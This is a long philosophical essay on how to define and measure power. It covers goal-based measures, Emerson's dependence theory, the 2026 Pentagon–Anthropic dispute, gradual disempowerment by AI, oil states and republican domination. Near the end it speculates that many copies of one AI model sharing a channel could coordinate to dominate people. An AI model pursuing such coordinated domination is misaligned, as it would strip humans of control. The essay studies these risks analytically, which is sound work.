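Suppose two neighbours can each run to an apple tree in 20 seconds, so each gets about half the apples. A year later, one takes 18 seconds and the other takes 12. Both can now catch buses they would once have missed, but the faster neighbour gets all the apples. Both have gained power if it is measured by what each can do alone, but the slower one has lost power under Hobbes's 1640 account, because he used to be level with his neighbour and is now behind.

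According to the encyclopedia entry *collective and distributive power*, the sociologist Talcott Parsons distinguished in a 1960 essay between the distributive power that A has over B and the collective power that A and B have together. Distributive power is prominent when the total amount of power is fixed, so that one party can gain only if another loses. Collective power is prominent when people cooperate and so increase their joint power over a third party.

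Parsons wanted to correct theories that treated power as zero-sum. But *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968) objects that his own account is at least as partisan, because it dismisses most of the disputed points about coercion as unimportant. The objection matters because the ability to accomplish goals and control over other people often grow together. For example, two airlines that merge may be able to run more flights and also charge a small town's passengers more.

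Ana's provider gained 4 bits and Ana gained 2, so the provider went from having 16 times as many attainable projects as she had to having 64 times as many. This alone does not give the provider any control over her, since most of its new projects may have nothing to do with her. The gap harms her if they want incompatible things, such as different prices for the assistant or the same hospital's translation contract, and the provider's new abilities help it get its way.

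### POWER with more than one player

Jacob Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extends POWER, Turner and colleagues' single-agent measure, to represent conflicts of this kind. It defines a player's POWER as the best reward she could expect if every other player kept to their current strategy, averaged over her possible goals.

In one game, Max and Ruth each show one side of a coin. Max wins if the sides match and Ruth wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 point and the loser gets −1, so their rewards always add up to 0. A game is called constant-sum if the players' total reward is the same for every outcome.

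If both players always show heads, Max wins every time and his POWER is 1. Ruth's POWER is also 1, because she could win every time by switching to tails. If Max learns to choose at random, Ruth can do no better than break even, so her POWER falls to 0. Max's stays at 1, because he could still beat her by always showing heads. If Ruth also learns to choose at random, Max's POWER falls to 0 too. The total falls from 2 to 1 to 0 as the players improve.

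Stavrianos proves that this holds for constant-sum games in general. The players' POWER adds up to at least the fixed total, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. He infers that power becomes scarcer as agents get better at taking their opportunities. One commenter found this obvious, since a better opponent leaves you less chance of getting what you want. Turner replied that he had at first wrongly expected the total to be the same at every level of skill.

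A goal-based measure can therefore represent rivalry if it includes the rivals. But Stavrianos's proof covers only games of pure conflict. He suspects that players with identical rewards can all have as much POWER as possible, and he left the cases in between for later work. Ana and her provider are one such case, because both gain if she keeps using the assistant but they disagree about what she should pay for it.

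Turner also mentions a kind of power that the measure leaves out, which comes from visibly giving up one's own options. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly tears off her steering wheel forces the other to swerve. A company that publishes fixed terms before any customer arrives has a milder version of this advantage, since each customer can only accept them or leave.

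### Could a complete list of goals record the loss?

Defenders of the goal-based definition can reply that outcomes people compete over are also goals. Winning the hospital contract against the provider's own bid is a goal, just as getting an apple is. If Ana could once have won the contract and now cannot, a complete list of her goals will include one she can no longer reach.

The reply is correct, but a measure can count a loss and still hide it behind larger gains. Suppose Ana could at first complete 4 kinds of project and secure two contested outcomes, and after the assistant arrived she could complete 16 kinds of project but secure neither outcome. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, her power rises from log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, to log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Counting the two losses reduces her gain from 2 bits to about 1.4, but the 12 new kinds of project outweigh them.

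We could give contested outcomes more weight. But to identify them, we would have to ask what Ana and the provider each want and who would prevail if they disagreed, which is what Weber's definition is about.

A total also does not show who gained from a loss. Ana's score would fall by the same amount whether a flood closed the hospital or the provider outbid her. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young made a related objection to treating power as "a kind of stuff" that individuals possess in greater or lesser amounts. She thought power was a relation, not a thing that can be distributed. A goal-based account can accommodate much of this if, instead of giving each person one number, it lists whose lives each of the provider's abilities affects and how.

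### Automated systems that decide for people

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) accepts that AI increases people's power to get things done, and expects language models to expand it greatly. But he thinks this raises mostly familiar questions about preventing harm and sharing benefits fairly, so he concentrates on power-over. He defines this as a relation in which A can significantly affect B's interests, options, beliefs and desires, but not vice versa.

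The last condition is doubtful, since a company's users can harm it by leaving together. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, notes that some people would reject it and that dropping it would change little in his argument. He still has reason to think the relation is usually lopsided, because a company is a group with rules for making decisions, while its users are what he calls an aggregate, which has no such structure. A company can decide to change its terms, but its users have to organise before they can decide anything together.

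Lazar's definition is broader than Dahl's in one respect. Under Lazar's definition, Alice exercises power over Bob when she breaks his arm, even if she doesn't get him to do anything.

Lazar uses the term "Automatic Authorities" for automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by substantially determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Officials use software to help allocate housing and visas, and lenders use it to decide who gets a loan. Search engines and AI assistants affect what people learn, and their designers have no neutral way to choose what information to provide because people disagree about which information matters.

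AI systems remove some of people's options and add others. A chatbot that refuses a request applies its maker's rules, often with no way to appeal. A social network that suggests a new contact, or shows a job advertisement to some users and not others, creates opportunities. Lazar counts this as power too, even when the user benefits. It resembles the offer to Jones, because the user can do more and the company has more influence over what she does.

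Lazar assesses such power by its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how substantially and reliably A can affect B. In one of his examples, software disables a leased car as soon as the driver misses a payment, whereas the lender once had to rely on uncertain debt collection. Suppose a lender used to collect a £1,000 penalty from one late payer in five, so the expected cost of paying late was £200. If software collects the penalty every time, the expected cost rises to £1,000, and the lender has more power over its borrowers even though the penalty is the same.

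Scope is how much of B's life A can affect, and it grows as people rely on computers for more of what they do. Concentration depends on how many people A has power over. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program that courts in several parts of the United States have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The chief executive of the company that makes it could influence thousands of cases by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Lazar argues that before such programs, nobody could have influenced bail decisions across so many jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts.

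Slight influence on each person can also add up to a large collective effect. If the tiny shift that Velez and colleagues measured in their covert experiment were real and reached every voter, it could decide a close referendum.

Lazar concludes that these systems increase the degree, scope and concentration of power. His examples show that they can, but he does not measure whether AI does so overall. Its effect probably depends on how people get access to it. Someone who runs a model on her own computer may be much less subject to its maker's power than to that of the company behind her search engine.

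Lazar's clearest case of control without an obvious loss of ability comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Apple and Google developed a Bluetooth protocol that let phones warn people who had been near an infected person, which gave phone users a new ability. The companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not support human contact tracers. Lazar objects that public health authorities should have made that choice, even if the companies made it well. Contact-tracing apps worked properly on iPhones and Android phones only if they used the protocol, so an authority that wanted a different balance between privacy and public health could not have an effective app.

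## Power as the other side of dependence

Apple and Google could impose their design because health authorities needed something that only the two companies could provide. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson built a general theory of power on this kind of dependence. He objected to how researchers ranked the powerful people in a community, as if power were a personal trait. Someone may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so Emerson thought it empty to say that a person has power without saying over whom.

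### Emerson's equation

In Emerson's account, A depends on B if B can help A reach a goal. A's dependence rises with how much A cares about the goal, and it falls as the goal becomes easier to reach without B. For example, an employee who would have to move across the country for an equally good job depends on her employer more than one who could find such a job across the street.

Emerson defines B's power over A as the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, whether or not B ever tries. His central claim is that the two quantities are equal:

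power of B over A = dependence of A on B

One of his examples is a builder who needs a loan. If only one lender will provide the money, it can insist on a high interest rate. If ten lenders will, the builder can borrow elsewhere, even though the first lender is as rich as before.

Emerson offered no units and left the exact relationship between the variables to experiment, so the equation shows whether power rises or falls, but not by how much. In experiments he reports, people conformed to a group more when they wanted more from it and less when other groups accepted them, which fits the theory.

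Emerson defines dependence through goals, so his theory corrects the goal-based definition of power more than it rejects it. If we can count the goals a person can reach, we can also count those she could reach without a particular supplier, and the difference roughly indicates her dependence on that supplier. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, losing the assistant would at first have reduced Ana's power by 2 bits, and now that her skills have faded it would reduce it by 3. Her power with the assistant has stayed at 4 bits, so a measure of only what she can do today misses the increase in her dependence.

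The guide is rough because it leaves out how much she wants those projects. If she were about to retire, the provider could not get much from her by threatening to withdraw the assistant.

### Four ways to rebalance a relation

Emerson thought unequal relations were unstable, because the stronger party tends to use its advantage and the weaker party then looks for relief. The weaker party can get some relief by changing its values until giving in hurts less, as children do when they adopt their parents' rules. Emerson calls this cost reduction, and it resembles Elster's adaptive preferences. It doesn't reduce the inequality, so the weaker party is just as exposed to the next demand.

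The relation itself changes only if one party's dependence rises or the other's falls. Emerson illustrates this with two children, A and B, who have nobody else to play with. A third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, so Emerson predicts that B will give way more often, though B is no less capable than before and A may never have meant to take charge.

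B can respond by losing interest in playing, which Emerson calls withdrawal, or by finding other friends. B can also make A want B's company more, usually by giving A admiration or some other mark of status. Finally, B and C can form a coalition and deal with A as a single party.

Making friends with C reduces A's power by giving B an alternative to A. Forming a coalition with C looks similar, but it increases B and C's power by preventing A from turning to one of them when the other refuses. Emerson's larger example of a coalition is organised labour. Customers of an AI company could do the equivalent of all four: stop caring about what the service does, keep a second supplier, make themselves valuable to the company, or negotiate together.

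### Partners, infants, bakers and robbers

Emerson disagrees with Hobbes's claim that equal and opposed powers destroy each other. On a scale from 0 to 10, two casual friends might depend on each other at 2, and two business partners who have put their savings into one shop at 9. Neither pair has what Emerson calls a power advantage, which is the difference between the two people's power over each other. But each business partner can get the other to give up a holiday, which neither friend could do. Mutual dependence protects people from one-sided demands while giving each a lot of power over the other.

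An infant is a harder case. It needs its parents for everything and has nowhere else to go, so their power over it is about as great as power can be. Yet Emerson also says that children can influence the people they depend on, and a crying infant can get its parents out of bed at night. Devoted parents care deeply about their child and could not replace it, which makes them highly dependent on it by his definition. The relation could then count as balanced, even though the parents make all the decisions, such as where the family lives.

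The equation fails here because it treats being loved as leverage. The parents respond to the infant's needs because they care about the infant, who cannot withhold anything on purpose or set terms. People can therefore be safe without leverage, as long as somebody keeps caring about them.

Emerson also mentions Hopi families, in which a child depends on many "mothers". The child needs as much care as any other, but each adult has less power over the child because that dependence is spread among them.

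A competitive market spreads dependence in a similar way. A man in a town with ten bakeries needs bread but does not need any particular baker, so none of them has much power over him. However, a price agreement or a failed harvest can affect all ten at once, and competition does not help him if he has no money. Competition among AI companies protects their customers in the same way and has the same limits. If the companies all rent computers from one supplier or adopt the same terms, customers gain little by switching.

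Threats fit the theory less well. Emerson believed his definition covered most or all forms of power that the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven had listed. A robber does control something his victim badly wants, her life, but it is strange to say that she depends on him, because she would be better off if he did not exist. The builder, by contrast, would be worse off without the lender. Unlike power based on threats, power based on dependence requires that the weaker party get something from the relation.

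### Organisations and their suppliers

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied this reasoning to organisations in their 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*. They argued that an organisation's dependence on a supplier has three sources: how important the resource is, how much say the supplier has over who gets it and how they use it, and how few others can provide it. A resource can be important without being expensive. Electricity may be a small part of a hospital's budget, but the hospital could hardly operate for a day without it.

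A company's AI bill is therefore a poor guide to its dependence. An insurer might spend 1% of its budget on an AI service that handles every claim. If it has dismissed the staff who used to do this, it could not quickly go back, and the supplier could raise its price several times over before the insurer would be better off leaving. Pfeffer and Salancik describe how organisations try to avoid such dependence, for instance by finding second suppliers, merging with their current ones or lobbying governments to regulate them.

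Governments can also punish their suppliers. In 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) clashed with Anthropic over the use of Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had since March 2025 used versions of Claude built for national security work. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

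In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that the law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The department held that the military, not a private company, should decide how to use the software within the law.

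On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the department had many other vendors. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, allowing six months for those that needed time to switch. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do business with the company.

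Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. The majority found that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's views on regulating AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

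A petition of 13 October asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, according to Clearinghouse's record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to do so.

### What gave each side its leverage

The California court thought it inconsistent for the government to threaten to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and then call it a danger. That inconsistency may be good evidence about the government's motives. But in Emerson's terms both actions make sense together, because a party that badly needs a supplier has reason both to control it and to stop needing it.

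The department reduced its dependence by finding alternatives. It already offered Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal, and added Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said in September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. He said the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", whatever one thought of the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

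The department had stopped using Claude by early October, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). It had used the model to analyse intelligence data through Maven, a system from the contractor Palantir. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact, as quoted in Stan's *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026). Michael and Sankar both had reasons to play down the difficulty of switching, but if they are even roughly right, Anthropic's leverage lasted only about as long as the phase-out.

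Hegseth also tried to take away Anthropic's alternatives. He forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even non-military work, which threatened its income from other customers. Emerson describes weak parties forming coalitions to cut off the other side's alternatives, but here a government did it by decree. Part of the government's power also came from a threat, since Trump warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

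The two courts emphasised different facts about Anthropic's power. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was in place. The appeals court's majority pointed to restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. These facts are compatible, because a supplier with no access to a model after delivery can still shape its behaviour beforehand and refuse to provide the next version. In a field where the leading model changes every few months, being able to refuse the next version may give a supplier more power than a remote off switch would.

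The department could escape Anthropic's terms because rival companies were willing to accept the department's. If every capable supplier had insisted on the same two restrictions, the department would have had to accept them, compel a company to drop them or build a model itself. Emerson's theory explains why switching worked, but not whether the department ought to have been free of the restrictions. It describes the switch in the same way whether we see an elected government escaping a private company's veto or a company losing business after refusing to help with surveillance.

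### When employers and states need people less

AI can also make people easier to replace. Emerson thinks we value physicists more than plumbers because physicists are harder to replace, not because physics is more important. If he is right, people can lose standing even if their job remains as useful as ever.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend this idea to whole societies. Their argument has four main steps:

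1. AI becomes able to do most or all human work.
2. Employers replace their staff, beginning with a freeze on entry-level hiring and continuing with layoffs at higher and higher levels.
3. Income then comes mainly from AI and other things that are not human labour, so companies and governments no longer need people in order to earn it.
4. Powerful actors invest in ordinary people largely because it pays, so they lose their incentive to do so.

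Drago and Laine conclude that the powerful may neglect everyone else, and that today's hierarchies may become permanent because people can no longer work their way up. They compare this with countries that live off natural resources and neglect citizens whose work they do not need to tax. Drago told the Limitless Podcast that the claim was about incentives, and that governments and companies were not guaranteed to stop caring about people.

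In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument that covers culture as well as companies and states. They first claim that these systems serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people to keep them running. A government that mistreats its officials and workers soon gets less done.

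Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI then becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, from factory work to companionship, and competition punishes organisations that don't adopt it. Societal systems then need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Companies that earn money without workers can also spend some of it on lobbying, and the resulting laws may make it easier to do without workers elsewhere. The paper concludes that people could lose their influence permanently, even without hostile AI or a sudden leap in its abilities.

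*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption would delay the process. But their political assumption, that people's influence depends so heavily on others' need for their work, is more doubtful.

### A generous income without leverage

If a country had 10 million workers who each earned £40,000 a year and paid £10,000 of it in tax, the government would collect £100 billion a year from them. A month-long general strike would stop the trains and cost the government more than £8 billion in tax.

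Years later, AI does all the work. The government taxes the companies that run it and pays each of the same 10 million people £80,000 a year. They have twice their old gross income and no job to go to, so they can travel, study and start projects they could never have afforded. Their power to accomplish any reasonable list of goals has grown.

But they can no longer strike. The government used to lose money when they stopped cooperating. Now it would lose no revenue if they all refused to cooperate for a month, and it would save about £67 billion if it stopped paying them for a month. Shops would still want them as customers, but only because the government gives them money to spend.

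They can still vote, and a government that has to win elections still needs their votes, so their leverage has shrunk but not disappeared. How much this matters depends on whether votes keep their force when a government needs nothing else from its people.

### Evidence from countries with oil

Political scientists have studied a version of this question for decades, because oil gives some governments an income that does not come from taxing their people. In a 2001 analysis of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, Michael Ross found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in wealth and several other factors.

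Ross found some support for three explanations. The first is that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spending high, so people have less reason to demand a say. The second is that these governments can afford larger security forces. The third is that oil brings wealth without the education and specialised jobs that help people organise. The first and third explanations are close to Drago and Laine's argument.

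In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that countries with oil differ from others in many ways unrelated to oil. They followed individual countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s. By then many governments had nationalised their oil industries and were collecting profits that had once gone to foreign companies. If that is correct, it supports the proposed mechanism, because rulers gain independence from their people only when they receive the money themselves.

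Norway is the best-known counterexample. It discovered its first large offshore oil field in 1969, more than half a century after all adults had gained the vote. It saves most of its oil revenue in a public fund, and since 2001 a fiscal guideline has tied government spending from the fund to its expected return. Norway has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. Overall, the research supports the claim that oil helps autocrats stay in power more than it supports the claim that oil destroys established democracies.

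People can lose political influence without being neglected, as Kuwait shows. Its government has long used oil revenue to provide citizens with public jobs, subsidies and free healthcare. In May 2024 the emir suspended the elected parliament for up to four years. One country's example cannot prove that oil caused this loss of influence, but Kuwaitis' position resembles that of the people with £80,000 a year. Drago and Laine's comparison therefore works better as a warning about lost influence than as a prediction of poverty.

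The evidence from oil may understate what AI could do. Norway's government still taxes wages and needs teachers, engineers and soldiers, and even an autocrat with oil needs people to guard the wells. No country has yet had a government that needs almost nobody's work, so there is no direct evidence on whether democracy would survive under one.

### Can institutions and ownership replace leverage?

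One reply to Drago and Laine is that people with little economic leverage already have protection. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many countries treat them well because they vote and other people care about them. Courts also protect people whom nobody needs, and the California court ruled for Anthropic after the department had moved most of its work to other companies.

Emerson's account of authority suggests where this reply may be weak. A university dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would support the dean, but they would support the lecturer if the dean ordered him to polish the dean's car. In this view, rules restrain powerful people because others would unite against anyone who broke them. A constitution would then restrain a government only while enough of the people the government relies on would refuse to help it break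 the law. If AI did the work of officials, police and soldiers, fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

Legislators could try to solve this by requiring automated agencies to obey court orders. That might work better than relying on the courage of individual officials. But the public would have to insist on this requirement while the government still needed their cooperation, and Norway's experience is some evidence that the timing matters.

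Ownership is another possible substitute. If people owned shares in AI companies, or ran capable models on their own computers, their income and abilities would depend less on other people's continued goodwill. How much less would depend on who controls the asset. Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly all its residents an annual dividend from a state fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he could, because the dividend depends on a yearly decision to spend the money.

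A share in a person's own name is harder to take away, though it too is only as secure as the courts that enforce it. It provides income but little control, since one shareholder among 10 million has almost no influence on a vote. Institutions and ownership can each replace some of the leverage people now get from being needed, but both work better if people secure them before losing that leverage.

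### Ana, her provider and her clients

Ana's position has worsened with both the provider and her clients. She depends on the provider more than she did at first, while the provider would lose very little if she cancelled her subscription. She needs work from her clients as much as before, but they depend on her less because they can now hire other translators who use the same assistant, or use it themselves.

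Her new abilities don't help her much in negotiations, because so many others have gained them too. If she were the only translator with the assistant, she could do no more kinds of project than she can now, but clients who wanted any of the 12 new kinds would have to come to her.

Emerson's remedies would work better against the provider than against Ana's clients. If translators refused to work for less than a certain fee, some clients would use AI instead. But if enough of the provider's customers threatened to leave together, it would risk losing their subscriptions. Ana could also find a second assistant as good as the first. She could still complete 16 kinds of project, so her power would stay at 4 bits, but she would lose none of it, rather than 3 bits, if the first provider withdrew its assistant.

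## Domination: being at another's mercy

A master lets his slave live as he pleases. The slave runs a farm, travels, marries and saves money, and achieves nearly all his goals. He has wants of his own and has never had to curb them, unlike the contented slave whose preferences always match his master's. But the master could stop him at any moment, and neither the law nor the neighbours would prevent it.

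Philosophers in the republican tradition, named after the Roman republic, hold that even a kind master dominates his slave. Philip Pettit, the tradition's leading modern defender, explains in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that the Romans contrasted the slave, who depended on the will of his *dominus*, or master, with the free person, who could make a standard range of choices regardless of what anyone else wanted.

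### Pettit's and Lovett's definitions

Pettit called this kind of freedom "antipower" in 1996 and "non-domination" a year later. Under his 1997 definition, one party dominates another if it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other would otherwise make for themselves. Interfering means removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it. He counts interference as arbitrary if nothing forces the interferer to take account of the other person's interests as that person sees them.

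In 2012 Pettit replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) supports the change, because "arbitrary" suggests power used without good reasons, and a master may have excellent reasons for what he does. "Uncontrolled" puts the emphasis on who is in charge. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, illustrates this with a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. She interferes on his terms when she makes him wait those 24 hours, but she would dominate him if she made him wait a week, even out of concern for his health.

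The political theorist Frank Lovett proposed a different definition in 2010, in which domination requires an imbalance of power, arbitrariness, and dependence, meaning that the weaker party cannot easily leave the relationship. He later dropped the requirement of imbalance, after Andreas Schmidt described two equally matched gunslingers who are each at the other's mercy. Unlike Pettit, Lovett considers power arbitrary unless it is reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about.

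These definitions can conflict. Lovett imagines a ruling group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules still favour the group, but he thinks they reduce its domination of everyone else. He once accepted that even apartheid might stop being domination if officials strictly followed its rules, though it would still be oppressive. Pettit would require that the people subject to the rules share control over them. The apartheid case suggests that predictable rules, though worth having, are not enough.

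An AI company could satisfy Lovett's condition by publishing its rules for closing accounts and letting an outside judge enforce them, even if it had written every rule itself. It could satisfy Pettit's only by giving its users some control over the rules.

### Interference, dependence and authority

Domination and interference can each occur alone. The kindly master dominates without interfering, and the friend with the key interferes without dominating.

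Dependence is also different from domination. A diabetic depends on her pharmacist for insulin, but if the law obliges him to sell it at a fixed price, he cannot use her need to control her. Someone can also be dominated by a person they need nothing from. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) gives the example of an armed mugger who finds you alone in a park at night. He dominates you for as long as you are there, whether or not he robs you.

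Legitimate authority is the hardest kind of power to separate from domination, because a state that taxes and imprisons people interferes with them constantly. Republican theorists answer that the state does not dominate its citizens if they control it through elections, the courts and a readiness to resist. Each citizen can demand only an equal share of this control, since a larger share would give her power over the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one voter among millions controls hardly anything, and that a "fair share" of control is a moral notion, which Pettit had hoped to keep out of his definition.

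Nobody can be completely protected from everyone else. Pettit therefore asks whether people can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. He calls this the eyeball test and applies it only to what he calls the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as where to live, what to say and whom to contract with. So having power over where a stranger sits in a café would not fail the test.

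### Does a count of goals miss the master?

The case of the kindly master suggests an argument against measuring power by goals:

1. The slave can achieve as many goals as a free person.
2. On the goal-based definition, people who can achieve the same goals have the same power.
3. The slave is nevertheless worse placed, because he is at his master's mercy.
4. A measure of goal achievement therefore misses a way in which the slave is worse placed.

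The first premise is slightly false as it stands, because having no master is also a goal. If a free neighbour can attain 64 goals, and the slave can attain the 63 others but not that one, the difference on Heitzig and Potham's measure is about 0.02 bits. The measure therefore does reflect the slave's condition, but gives it no more weight than the loss of a minor hobby.

Someone could also reject the first premise by counting only the goals that the slave could reach whatever the master wanted. Dowding's definition of power works this way, and it would give the slave a very low score. However, the definition needs a rule for which changes in other people's wants to consider. We could consider only changes in what a person with uncontrolled power over the slave wants. That would give the right answer, but only because we had already identified who dominates whom.

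The second premise follows from the definition, provided both people can reach their goals equally reliably. Over a lifetime they probably can't, because the master may become angry, lose his fortune, or die and leave the slave to a cruel son. A careful measure of power would include these risks.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. A defender of the goal-based definition can accept that premise and still deny that the slave lacks power, since Morriss distinguished lacking power from being in someone else's power. This saves the definition as an account of ability, but the defender must concede that being able to accomplish many goals does not show that a person is in a good position.

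### Is the loss only a matter of probability?

Ian Carter and the philosopher Matthew Kramer think that an ordinary account of freedom, based on the probability of interference, can already explain what the slave has lost. They consider combinations of actions as well as single ones. The slave can farm, and he can insult his master, but he probably can't insult his master and keep the farm, so he has fewer combinations open to him than a free person. If the master would never interfere, whatever the slave did, they see no loss of freedom left to explain.

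Kramer supports this with the case of a gentle giant who could easily subjugate his neighbours but doesn't want to and keeps to himself. It seems strange to say that he makes them less free just by being strong.

The dispute is easier to follow if we divide the probability of interference into two factors:

P(interference) = P(inclined to interfere) × P(interferes if inclined)

Suppose a kindly master has a 1% chance each year of wanting to seize his slave's savings, and nothing would stop him if he did. The chance of a seizure is 1% × 100% = 1%. A free man has a hostile neighbour with a 50% chance of wanting to seize his savings, but the law would deter or stop the neighbour 98% of the time, so the chance of a seizure is 50% × 2% = 1%. Carter and Kramer would regard the two threats as equal. Republicans care separately about how likely each man would be to seize the savings if he wanted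 to, which is 100% for the master and 2% for the neighbour.

Lovett and Pettit deny that they neglect probability. They want non-interference to be as probable as possible in each situation where someone is inclined to interfere, however unlikely that situation is. Pettit also points out that if only the overall probability mattered, the slave could make himself freer by flattering his master. In a passage Simpson quotes, Pettit denies that people can free themselves by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet".

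Carter and Kramer can answer that a slave who flatters his master gives up every combination of actions that includes speaking his mind. This is a good answer when the master expects flattery, but it explains less when he expects nothing. Steven Lukes writes in a preface published by Circus Bazaar that people may stop obeying a threat that nobody ever carries out, which counts in Carter and Kramer's favour.

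Carter and Kramer's approach is sufficient for predicting how often people will suffer interference, but the second factor deserves separate attention in deciding what to reform. The slave has no defence if his master's mood changes, while the free man is protected whatever his neighbour's mood.

The gentle giant is still an awkward case for republicans, and so are loving parents. Pettit has said that in a world without law, all parents would dominate their children, whether or not they cared for them. The philosophers Marilyn Friedman and Eva Kittay object that this makes ordinary care look suspect. They would call a relationship domination only if it involved actual or attempted abuse. But Victoria Costa replies that this would exclude a wife who avoids her husband's violence by placating him. Her reply is persuasive, and we can accept it without thinking badly of loving parents. We only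 have to want a law that protects their children if the parents stop caring for them.

### Could any group of people be a master?

Simpson argues that nobody can have republican freedom. He imagines a slave with three kind masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere with the slave on his own, though any two could do it together. If one master's kindness is not enough to free a slave, he argues, the kindness of three cannot be enough either.

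The same reasoning applies to any group of neighbours who could overpower someone if they joined forces. More police would not help, because they can join forces too. Republicans cannot simply dismiss the power of people who have not yet organised, because they rely on it when they say that citizens control the state by being able to resist it. Simpson concludes that freedom partly depends on other people's virtue.

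Lovett and Pettit reply with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby who wanted to attack her together would each have to know that the other wanted to, know that the other knew this, and share a plan, such as where and when to meet. Strangers seldom meet these conditions, and someone who asked around for an accomplice would run a considerable risk. So the neighbours are not able to attack her now, though they might become able to.

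White customers in a café in the segregated American South did meet the conditions. Each knew that if he told a Black customer to leave, the others would back him. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a capable team, and they hold that it dominates people even while its members are only drinking coffee. Citizens can be a capable team for a better cause if they know that others will support a protest against a government that breaks the constitution.

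Lovett and Pettit's reply works well for strangers in a park but less well for Simpson's three masters, who could easily agree to act together. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave would have reason to fear the masters but maintain that they do not yet dominate him, a distinction that seems very slight from the slave's position. Their reply also makes domination depend on how hard it is to coordinate. Many copies of one AI model that share a communication channel could meet the conditions for domination far more easily than strangers in a park.

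### Power or inferiority?

Niko Kolodny agrees that the slave has a serious complaint but explains it differently. In his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, he argues that people object to being another person's inferior. A person can be inferior because someone else has power over her, because she has less influence over third parties, or because others unjustly show her less respect. The complaint is weaker if the inequality is brief, limited to one part of life or easy to escape.

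Kolodny thinks republicans worry too much about what might happen in other possible worlds. Pettit answers by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It is possible *for* the master to take the slave's farm today, which is a fact about the actual master. It is also possible *that* a stranger will one day gain such power over a free man, but until that happens the stranger does not dominate him.

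Pettit tests the two views on Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give the husband power over his wife. As Pettit reads Kolodny, Torvald could stop subordinating Nora by regretting his power and never using it. Pettit thinks she would still need the law to change. Pettit's account is better on this point, because Torvald could stop regretting his power at any time.

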